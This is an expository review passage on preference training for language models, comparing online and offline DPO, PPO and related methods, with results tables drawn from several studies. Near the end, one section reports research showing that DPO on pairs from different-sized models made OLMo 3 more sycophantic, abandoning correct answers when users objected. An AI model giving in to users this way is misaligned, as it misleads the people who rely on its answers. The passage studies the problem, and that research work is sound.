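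The original pairs already had this property because, before preference training, Tang and colleagues had trained the starting model to imitate both responses in every pair. Offline training therefore had better conditions in their experiment than it would for a developer who downloads labeled pairs from unrelated models.

Bai and colleagues found that labels on newer responses are more useful, but they used those labels to train a reward model, so their finding doesn't conflict with these results. A label on a strong policy's response can apparently improve a reward model but do little for a weaker policy that trains on it directly.

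Tang and colleagues never collected new labels to update the preference model during an online run, so their experiments don't show that on-policy samples help more than new labels would have.

### Ranking responses and writing them

A policy trained with DPO or IPO also works as a classifier. It scores each response by the log-ratio $h(y)$, and the higher-scoring response is the predicted winner. Tang and colleagues found that the separate preference models classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. The online arm might therefore have won because it used a more accurate classifier.

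But how well a policy ranked pairs was nearly unrelated to how well it wrote responses. Among offline policies, higher accuracy on the fixed pairs did not come with a higher win rate. The online policies wrote better responses, yet they classified slightly fewer than half of the fixed pairs correctly. Improving an offline policy's accuracy on pairs is therefore unlikely to improve its responses much.

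Offline training also made the winning responses less likely than they were under the starting model. The loss still fell because the losing responses became even less likely. This resembles the three-response example, in which a policy can fit the label while moving most of its probability to a response nobody compared. Online training also made the original winning responses less likely, but it moved probability toward new responses that the preference model had scored.

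### Where the gap narrows

Chat Arena was an exception to the shuffling result. There, the shuffled pairs brought the offline policy much closer to the online one, so the order of the data mattered less. But only an online run can produce those pairs, so a developer would still have to do the sampling.

The results also depend on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a best-of-2 loss, which raises the probability of the winner and ignores the loser. Online training kept its lead on the other datasets they tested, but on Chat Arena the offline policy matched it and did slightly better at high KL divergence. With this loss, a policy trained on shuffled online pairs did about as well as the online policy. So the damage from shuffling probably comes largely from lowering the probability of losers, which may be risky when the policy would almost never write them.

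Larger policies also reduced the difference. Tang and colleagues trained policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on three tasks, keeping the same small preference model. On two of the tasks, the gap between shuffled and online data shrank considerably with size. The gap between the original pairs and online data also shrank, but much more slowly. If the trend continues well beyond 11 billion parameters, which these experiments can't establish, the order of the data may matter little for today's much larger models, while judged samples from a range of policies would still help.

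### PPO against DPO on the same labels

Xu and colleagues compared the two standard methods, DPO and PPO, on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They used about 170,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. A reward model that was not used in training scored the finished policies. The starting model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718.

Human evaluators agreed with that ordering. Four of them judged each pair of responses, and PPO won 45% of the comparisons to DPO's 29%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts and favored PPO by 42 to 30. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so the human result and the reward scores are stronger evidence.

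Xu and colleagues also ran DPO in rounds without collecting new labels, using a learned reward model to pick the winners among the latest policy's responses. This version scored 0.678, closing more than 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. Human evaluators preferred PPO to it by only 38% to 33%. Most of PPO's advantage on this dataset therefore seems to come from scored on-policy samples, which DPO can also use.

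The gap was much wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons that Xu and colleagues used to train models to put safety before helpfulness:

| Method | Safe responses, general starting model | Safe responses, starting model also trained on the dataset's safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the labeled pairs | 55.4% | 71.8% |
| PPO | 99.5% | 99.6% |

DPO did better when the starting model already wrote responses like those in the dataset, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding about proximity. PPO barely depended on it. Running DPO in rounds from the second starting model raised the safety rate to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. But its responses remained much less helpful than PPO's, so sampling fixed only part of the problem. (The paper's main results list 95.8% for DPO, but that run discarded every pair in which both responses had the same safety label.)

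Xu and colleagues report even larger gaps on programming tasks. In those runs, PPO received the results of software tests on each new program, so the methods compared didn't have the same information.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference. They trained TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. Four of the datasets had 60,908 labeled pairs each, and the fifth, Chatbot Arena, had about 20,000. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and took the prompts for PPO from the same dataset.

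PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, over 11 benchmarks that mostly test specific skills. Its lead averaged 0.7 points, ranging from 0.1 on HH-RLHF to 1.2 on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena. By comparison, DPO's average score varied by more than 4 points across the datasets.

The difference between PPO and DPO varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but almost all of that gain came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO made the model much less safe and PPO reduced safety by less. On the other four datasets, safety scores differed by less than a point. PPO also scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, possibly because its models more often worked through problems step by step.

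On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares whole responses, PPO's average lead was 3.4 points. This kind of comparison is closer to what Xu and colleagues measured than a factual quiz is, which may partly explain why the two papers leave such different impressions. A method that changes which responses a model tends to write may have little effect on its factual knowledge.

### Changing only how often the sampler is updated

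PPO and DPO differ in many ways besides sampling. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and the source of the scores the same, and varied how often they copied the current policy to the sampler, which generates the responses. Offline runs kept sampling from the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Online runs updated the sampler after every training step, and other runs updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

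The training covered two kinds of task, neither of which required new preference labels. For general requests, an existing reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. For math, a program checked the final answers against known solutions.

| Training steps between sampler updates | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
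| No training | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Never updated (offline) | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| 100 | not reported | not reported | 58.9% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 49.8 | not tested |
| 1 (online) | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |

On AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 model to judge answers to open-ended requests, offline training gained about 26 points over the starting model, and updating the model that generates the samples at every step gained another 30. On Math500, the corresponding gains were about 6 and 5 points. Both methods learned from the same reward model or answer checker, so a better one can't explain the difference.

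Updating every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating every step on AlpacaEval, though not on Arena-Hard. For math, even 100 steps between updates caused no visible harm. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' result for light shuffling. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. It performed about as well as online DPO overall, which is further evidence that the source of the samples matters more than the algorithm.

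Lanchantin and colleagues did not match the policies for KL divergence. In some runs, they also updated DPO's reference model along with the sampler, which lets a policy move further from where it started. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving further rather than from training on better-matched pairs. Length may also explain part of the gain, since the reward model gave higher scores to long answers and online policies learned to write longer ones. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AlpacaEval's win rates correct for length and Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score.

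The reward model had also already been trained on someone else's labels before the experiment began. That doesn't bias the comparison, since both arms used the same reward model, but it means the developer starts with a good one, so the experiment can't show how many labels it takes to train one.

### A reward model adds no information

It is odd that a policy trained through a reward model often beats one trained directly on the labels, because the labels contain everything the training process can learn about the labeler's preferences. By the data processing inequality, fitting a reward model to the labels can lose information about those preferences but can't add any. The policy's own samples can't add any either, because the policy generates them without input from the labeler.

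*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the puzzle harder by proving that, under ideal conditions, DPO and PPO with a learned reward model produce the same policy. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that DPO uses implicitly, which have the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Fitting it to the labels is then the same problem as DPO, and PPO returns the policy that DPO finds. This holds for any number of labels, whatever responses they cover, as long as the optimization is perfect and the policy can represent the solution.

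Since real training doesn't behave this way, one of the ideal conditions must fail. Swamy and colleagues investigated this using a summarization task with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used DPO as the optimizer in both arms and trained reward models and offline policies on the same data from the same starting checkpoint. They report evidence against several common explanations, including that on-policy sampling merely makes optimization easier, but they don't claim to have ruled these out as partial causes.

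Their explanation is that judging a response is often easier than writing one, which they call a generation–verification gap. Suppose labelers mostly prefer summaries that invent nothing. A model might learn from a few thousand labels to notice invented facts in a finished summary. Learning to write summaries without invented facts is harder. Many policies would fit the same labels, and most would have flaws the labels don't expose. DPO must choose among all those policies directly. The two-stage method first finds a fairly simple rule for judging, then searches only among policies that do well under such a rule.

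This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what a perfect learner could extract from the labels. An actual network falls short of that limit, and a method that uses more computation on the same labels can get closer to it.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation has some weaknesses. Simple rules are hard to identify in advance, since developers often use reward models at least as large as their policies. They argue that the rule can be easier to learn even when both networks are the same size, but that makes simplicity difficult to measure separately from the result it is meant to explain. Most of their analysis also relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which they concede is a poor assumption for labels pooled from many people.

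The experiments with scored fixed pairs suggest that having a simple judge doesn't explain the whole benefit. If it did, a fixed dataset with that judge's verdicts should provide most of the gain, but Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs had such a dataset and still did much worse. Verdicts on the starting model's responses may be a poor guide to how the judge would score a better policy's responses. But Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset included verdicts on responses from the whole course of training, and with the IPO loss it fell short too. A simple judge may be necessary for the gain, but the policy also seems to need the judge's verdicts on responses close to what it currently writes.

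Ivison and colleagues' results with larger reward models are mixed evidence. They replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback labels. The larger model was much better at choosing the best of 16 responses, but the policy that PPO trained against it improved by only 0.6 points on average. Most of that gain came from grade-school math, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model that judges responses better does not necessarily produce a policy that writes better ones, although in math, checking an answer is plausibly easier than finding it.

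### Were the offline runs badly tuned?

DPO is sensitive to its settings, and a researcher who expects online training to win may tune the offline baseline less carefully. The published experiments vary in how well they guard against this.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the uneven tuning favored the offline arm. They varied its learning rate, penalty weight and training length, and used the best results at each KL divergence. The online arm used one configuration throughout. That configuration had been tuned extensively in earlier work on the summarization task, but the online arm also won on three datasets for which nobody had tuned it.

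In pilot runs, Ivison and colleagues tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. For PPO, they tried four penalty weights, several batch sizes and different lengths of training. Their comparison is probably the fairest of the group, and it has the smallest gap between the two methods.

Lanchantin and colleagues chose their training settings by task. They note that their settings for general requests, which suited frequent sampler updates, made training unstable when they updated the sampler only every 100 steps. Offline training might therefore have done better with its own settings, but a 30-point gap on AlpacaEval still seems too large for tuning alone to explain.

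Xu and colleagues are more vulnerable to the criticism. They improved PPO with three techniques: normalizing the estimated benefit of each action, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. But on HH-RLHF, PPO already scored 0.706 without these techniques, so they account for very little of its lead over DPO's 0.611. For DPO, Xu and colleagues swept the batch size and tested $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which changed the score by only 0.014.

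That range may have been too high. Ivison and colleagues, whose pilot runs included the same HH-RLHF data, found that DPO worked best at a $\beta$ of 0.01, one fifth of the lowest value Xu and colleagues tried. With that setting, DPO came within 0.1 points of PPO on HH-RLHF. The two groups used different models and measures of quality, so a lower $\beta$ might not have closed the gap for Xu and colleagues. But they may well have overestimated PPO's advantage on this dataset.

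## The case that a fixed dataset is enough

Many developers never collect fresh labels and instead train with DPO on a public set of labeled pairs or a set they build from other models' responses. Defenders argue that a well-built fixed dataset can match or beat pairs generated by the model being trained, particularly if stronger models supply the responses. Developers also pay for the labels only once, can reuse them for later models, and don't need labelers on call.

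The view that a fixed dataset is enough combines two claims, that all the labels can be collected before training and that models other than the one being trained can write the responses. A developer can accept one without the other. For example, a developer who accepts only the first could label one large batch of the starting model's own responses.

### One dataset, many models

Models trained on the same fixed dataset can share the cost of labeling it. For UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, a pool of language models wrote four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored them all. Ivison and colleagues used it in 2024, and other groups were still training new models on it in 2025. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a similar dataset built from 271,000 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues,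 2025) estimates that this judging cost about $10,000, or about $1,000 per model if ten models train on the dataset. Fresh labels are harder to share because they compare responses from one particular policy.

Reusing data saves more when every training sample needs a live environment. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer hard questions by searching the web. In a trial of online reinforcement learning, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Their final agent instead learned from 33,000 example trajectories and about 21,000 preference pairs. They report a search cost of zero for training it, which appears to exclude the searches needed to collect that data. But anyone who reuses the published data avoids those searches too.

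The agent scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese. WebSailor-32B, a larger agent that did have online training, scored 25.5, but WebExplorer-8B, which is similar in size to the agent, reached 31.8 with online training. These systems also differ in many other ways, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of online training. The same results table lists scores for two other agents before and after online training. One rose from 28.3 to 44.1 and the other fell from 15.7 to 15.1, so the value of online training evidently varies a lot.

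An earlier version of the agent generated the preference pairs, and another model scored them. The pairs added only 2.4 points to the agent's score. This is evidence that labels can be collected in one batch, but it doesn't show that other models should write the responses.

### Five models on the same pairs

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained five models with DPO on the UltraFeedback prompts to compare two sources of responses. One source was the dataset's pool of outside models. The other was the current model, which wrote two responses to each prompt. PairRM, a small preference model, labeled the pairs from both sources. Each model had two rounds of training, and each round could use pairs from either source.

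The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Starting model | Before training | Outside pairs, one round | Own pairs, one round | Outside, then outside | Outside, then own | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr 7B (supervised version) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
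| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from outside pairs as from its own. Llama did better on its own pairs from the start. The three weakest models, Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, did better on outside pairs throughout, and all three scored lower after one round on their own pairs. However, AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to 0.8 points. The drops for Qwen and Pythia could easily be noise, and Pythia also fell after a round on outside pairs. Phi-2's drop of 1.6 points is the most convincing.

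All the first-round pairs are fixed data, including the model's own, so Llama's 6.3-point lead with its own pairs supports using the model's own responses but isn't evidence for or against fresh labels. Only the second round on own pairs adds fresh labels. After a first round on outside pairs, it added 12.8 points for Llama and 12.5 for Zephyr, the two stronger models, while a second round on outside pairs added 0.1 and 3.0.

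The two arms probably didn't use the same number of labels in that second round, because the outside arm seems to have reused its roughly 61,000 pairs while the fresh arm used a newly labeled set. Still, one round on Llama's own pairs beat two rounds on outside pairs, 34.0% to 27.8%, with about the same number of labels.

### Two stages of alignment

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about what the labeler likes and rarely writes a response the labeler would rate highly. Training it on comparisons between its own poor responses helps little, so it needs varied examples from other sources. In the second stage, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes fairly good responses and gains more from comparisons among high-quality ones, which its own samples can now provide.

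To find out which stage a model is in, they take two of its responses and two from the fixed dataset for the same prompt, and have the labeler judge all four cross-pairings. If the dataset's responses win more often over many prompts, the model is in the first stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise it should train on its own responses. Before training, Llama's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40%, Qwen's 35%, Phi-2's 23% and Pythia's 22%. After one round on outside pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. (The paper's formula for this score gives the opposite share, but its algorithm and results fit only this reading.)

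The test picked the better data for 14 of 15 checkpoints, although the differences for Pythia were all under a point. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but training on outside pairs still improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for training on its own pairs.

When a model does the labeling, the test takes little computing. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts and estimate that the test took 3.2% as much computing as one pass of DPO training. If people did the labeling, four comparisons for each of 2,000 prompts would require 8,000 labels, about 13% of the number in the fixed dataset. A few hundred prompts would probably be enough unless the result was close.

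The account supports training on outside pairs before fresh ones better than it supports using fixed data alone. Zephyr's best result came from outside pairs followed by fresh ones. Llama was the only model that could skip the outside pairs, and Meta had already trained it with RLHF. Developers today mostly start from models stronger than any of these five, so more of them should be able to skip the outside pairs too, unless the dataset's responses have improved just as much.

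Training on outside pairs and then fresh ones has also failed on a strong model. When Sun and colleagues did this with SLiC-HF, another loss for labeled pairs, instead of DPO, Llama's win rate fell to 12.7%, about half its original level. They suspect the loss caused the drop, since they saw no such collapse with DPO.

### Is it variety or contrast?

Sun and colleagues tested whether Zephyr just needed better-written examples by having Llama write both responses in every pair. A GPT-4 judge preferred Llama's responses to the winning responses in UltraFeedback about 59% of the time, but one round of training on Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 8.6 points with Llama's pairs and 3.0 with UltraFeedback's.

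They conclude that variety matters first and quality later. But they measure variety by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair, which may also reflect how much better one response is than the other. Two samples from the same model tend to be similar in quality. UltraFeedback's pairs come from several models, and each pair includes the response that GPT-4 scored highest out of four. Zephyr may have benefited from this clear contrast in quality rather than from variety.

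That selection also affects the label count. PairRM gave one label per pair in both arms, but the outside pairs also carried information from GPT-4's scores for about 256,000 responses. Each of the model's own pairs consisted of two random samples, and no judge had picked out a good one beforehand.

### The quality of the preferred response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a fixed dataset's success depends mainly on its preferred responses. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter starting model on different combinations of those responses. Each result is an average of three runs.

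When the best response was always the preferred one, changing the rejected response from worst to second-best lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the worst response was always the rejected one, changing the preferred response from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between the two, so a further test separated these effects. Better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed similar, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the preferred responses stayed the same.

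Their theoretical argument starts from how often a response appears among winners, $\pi_w(y\mid x)$, and among losers, $\pi_l(y\mid x)$. If winners and losers are independent draws, the odds that $y_1$ is the winner of a pair are

$$\frac{\pi_w(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_l(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_w(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_l(y_1\mid x)}$$

DPO models the same odds as $e^{\beta[h(y_1)-h(y_2)]}$, where $h$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the starting model. Setting the two equal gives the policy that minimizes the DPO loss:

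$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta=1$ and the losers come from the starting model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the policy exactly matches the distribution of winners. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the winners limit how good the policy can become.

At the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use, the formula doesn't imply such a limit. Suppose 30% of winners and 20% of losers contain a worked example. The winners' odds of containing one are about 1.7 times the losers'. With $\beta=0.1$, minimizing the DPO loss multiplies the policy's odds by that ratio to the tenth power, or about 220. A policy that began with worked examples in a quarter of its responses would end with them in almost all, far above the winners' 30%. Real training stops short of that minimum,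 but the policy can still move past the responses it learns from.

One of their experiments gives a different reason to doubt how much the labels contribute. They kept the best responses as winners and used the current policy's samples as losers. In theory, lowering the probability of a policy's own samples has no effect on average, to a first approximation, so this should amount to imitating the winners. From a starting point of 12.7%, the policy's win rate rose to 37.6%, close to the 35.8% reached by plain imitation of the winners. Most of the gain on this measure was therefore available without any comparisons, given good responses to imitate.

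Pan and colleagues also mixed some of the model's own (on-policy) responses into the fixed dataset. When these made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% if the dataset's preferred responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% if they were poor. Raising the share to 20% made no further difference. The researchers did not test higher shares because earlier work had found that training could become unstable. With good preferred responses, the 10% addition also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 2 points.

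### More rounds on the same data

Two of Pan's coauthors also worked on Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, which favors repeated rounds. In its simplest model, the policy outputs a number near $w^\top x$, and the labeler prefers numbers near $w^{*\top}x$. Each round uses the latest policy as DPO's reference model. After $t$ rounds, the remaining error is

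$$w_t-w^{*}=\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}\,(w_0-w^{*})$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the starting policy's outputs. If $\beta=2\sigma_0^2$, the error falls to a half after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three.

This result comes from resetting the reference model, not from fresh labels. The proof assumes unlimited data that could include any possible response, and a fixed dataset with that property would work just as well. Sun and colleagues reset the reference model in the same way when they trained twice on outside pairs, but the second round barely improved Llama. Real datasets fall far short of including every possible response.

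Kim and colleagues also tried two rounds with Tülu 3's starting model. In the first, they replaced UltraFeedback's preferred responses with the starting model's own best samples, as judged by a reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time. A second round, with samples from the improved policy, raised this to 58.6%. The second policy also had more training, so better samples may not explain the whole gain. But the starting model's own best responses worked at least as well as the outside models' responses, which weakens the case for having other models write the preferred responses.

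### Good results from weak responses

Geng and colleagues argue that preferred responses don't need to be good. They began with a model that used about six bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned from the pairs to use more headings, and it used far too many.

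They then rebuilt the Tülu 3 dataset without strong models or a judge. For each prompt, one small model wrote the preferred response and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. They trained the same starting model on each version:

| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred over 1B | 61.1 |
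| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The best of these datasets matched the original without any purchased labels. The original drew on a pool that included responses from both the model itself and other models, so leaving out on-policy data didn't hurt here. However, the experiment didn't test a dataset made only from the model's own responses, which might have done better than either.

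Across a larger set of 21 model pairings, scores rose as the difference in quality between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered only up to about the level of the policy being trained. Training on a 72-billion-parameter model's responses paired with those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses better than the policy's own. Tang and colleagues similarly gained little from pairs that a strong policy had written.

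These results conflict with Pan's less than they seem to. If even Pan's narrow gaps were above the threshold, widening them would have had little effect. The choice of test also matters, since better preferred responses raised Pan's AlpacaEval scores by about 11 points but grade-school math scores by only 1, and Geng's average consists mostly of tests of specific skills.

OLMo 3, a later open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used this method at scale. Of the 260,000 pairs in its preference dataset, 125,000 have a preferred response written by Qwen3-32B and a rejected one written by Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, and the last 10,000 are longer conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the responses didn't improve on the previous dataset until the developers also increased the contrast between the two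 responses in each pair. The two main kinds of pair improved different skills, so combining them worked best. The best number of pairs also varied by task, so a larger fixed dataset isn't always better.

### What else the pairs teach

A model trained on preference pairs from two different models learns every consistent difference between them, including unwanted ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example in OLMo 3. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

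The pairs from the two Qwen3 models caused most of the increase. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the log-ratio of the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Pan's formula would predict this, since DPO amplifies whatever is more common among preferred responses than rejected ones.

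Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and the preferred response didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. Removing as many as 60,000 examples had little effect. Pairs that GPT-4.1 judged caused less than half as much of the increase, probably because many different models wrote the preferred responses.

Comparing two samples from one model would avoid this problem, because neither response comes from a more sycophantic writer. A labeler who likes agreement could still reintroduce the bias, but it would then come from the judgments the developer paid for, where the developer might think to look for it.

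The outside models also provide supervision that the label count doesn't include. Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average score as Tülu 3's starting model, but it scored 63.1 on a test of competition math, while the starting model scored 31.2. After training, the starting model's score rose to 42.6, and some of that gain may have come from being paired with a model that was much better at math. Other developers had also paid to train these small models to follow instructions, so a dataset with no purchased labels can still depend on a great deal of earlier labeling.

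### When no stronger model exists

A developer with the strongest model available can't get better responses from another model, but the results from weak pairs suggest that a fixed dataset can still be useful. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. With UltraFeedback pairs only from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 64.5. An old dataset can therefore help a newer model, though by much less than the 6 points that Tülu 3's starting model gained. Llama had already been through preference training, which probably left less room to improve.

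Preferring the larger model's response can replace labels only for qualities that improve with model size. For the small Qwen pairs, GPT-4o agreed with this size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels instead gave a similar average score. But GPT-4o's labels did help with truthfulness, raising the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4. In Ziegler and colleagues' simple style tasks, fixed labels did as well as fresh ones, but people still had to say which style they wanted. A developer can't make a model less sycophantic by preferring large models' responses over small ones', and reversing the preference would also teach the policy to write like the weaker model.

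## Whether extra, fresh or better-chosen labels explain the gain

Papers that collect labels during training often report large gains over a fixed dataset. It helps to check how many labels each run used and who supplied them before crediting those gains to fresh labels. Later work often cites Guo and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) in favor of online training.

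| Comparison | Labeler | Number of labels | What remains after counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Online run: PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. Fixed run: people | Online: about 512,000 by the time it overtook the fixed run. Fixed: one published dataset, reused | A gain from repeatedly querying a strong judge, which could come from fresher labels or from more of them |
| Xiong and colleagues | UltraRM-13B, a reward model, for both runs | 77,000 in each run | A small gain over the best method without new labels |
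| Dong and colleagues | A model trained on public preference datasets | No new labels. The model judged responses to 60,000 prompts | Possible evidence for on-policy samples, but none for fresh labels |

In the third comparison, Dong and colleagues used a trained reward model in place of human labels, which open-source groups can rarely afford to collect during training. They suspect this helps because a reward model generalizes better than a policy. If so, the gain comes from making better use of old labels. A fair fixed-data baseline would also need all the public labels used to train the reward model.

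### More labels from a stronger judge

On the TL;DR summarization task, Guo and colleagues found that offline DPO was ahead of online DPO early in training. Offline DPO's win rate against the starting model then dropped sharply at around step 3,500, and online DPO overtook it after about 4,000 steps. At 128 pairs per step, the online run had used about 512,000 labels by then. Based on that run, a developer who could collect only 200,000 labels would have done better with the fixed dataset. But the online run used each label only once and wasn't designed to save labels, so a different online setup might have overtaken offline DPO sooner.

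Guo and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each method for the human evaluation, so the collapse of the offline run doesn't explain the final result. Raters preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time and the offline model's 8%, with the rest tied. The online model wrote longer summaries, but raters also scored its summaries higher than the offline model's when comparing summaries of similar length.

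The choice of judge made a large difference. Guo and colleagues repeated the online run with smaller versions of PaLM 2 as the judge, then had another model, Gemini Pro, compare the results with offline DPO. The online policy won 82% of the time with the largest judge, 47% with the middle one and 36% with the smallest, which was the same size as the policy. Fresh labels from a weak judge were therefore worth less than fixed labels from people on this task. (On a helpfulness task with a larger policy, labels from the smallest judge still beat offline DPO 59% of the time.)

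Judge quality doesn't fully explain the gain either. Guo and colleagues also trained a policy with RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which a reward model learns from the large judge's labels and then scores the policy's own samples. Online DPO beat this policy 82% of the time. To remove the difference in algorithm, they reran online DPO with RLAIF's frozen reward model in place of the judge. This version won less than 30% of comparisons with the version that used the judge directly.

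Both versions trained on their own samples with the same loss, and their preferences came originally from the same judge, so on-policy samples can't explain the gap. But querying the judge at every step supplied fresher labels and many more of them. Training a reward model on an equally large set of labels, all collected in advance, would have separated the two effects, but Guo and colleagues didn't run that test.

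### Buying the same 77,000 labels in rounds

Xiong and colleagues did match the number of labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and used UltraRM-13B to label the responses. The fixed run used 77,000 labeled pairs from the starting model. The fresh run began with 25,000 of those pairs and added 52,000 newly labeled pairs during training. Each new pair contained one response from the current policy and one from the starting model, the kind of pair that worked best for Tang and colleagues.

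They also tested two methods that train on new samples without collecting new labels. In rejection sampling optimization (RSO), a reward model fitted to the fixed labels scores the policy's responses, those with higher scores are more likely to be accepted, and DPO trains on the accepted ones. However, nearly every response may be rejected. If a typical response scores one point below the best possible one and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, its chance of acceptance is about $e^{-1/0.1}$, or 1 in 22,000. With a weight of 0.5, it is about 1 in 7. Their multi-step version of RSO therefore starts with a weight of 0.5 and lowers it to 0.3 and then 0.1, training a better policy to sample from at each stage.

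UltraRM-13B also scored the finished policies:

| Method | New labels during training | Reward on test prompts | Reward on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred responses | 0 | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| DPO | 0 | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | 0 | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | 0 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| DPO in rounds with fresh labels | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Fresh labels raised the reward by 0.52 over ordinary DPO, but multi-step RSO raised it by 0.44, or 85% as much, with no new labels. On prompts from the other dataset, it achieved 93% of the gain from fresh labels. Therefore, most of the apparent benefit of online training in this experiment came from using the same labels better.

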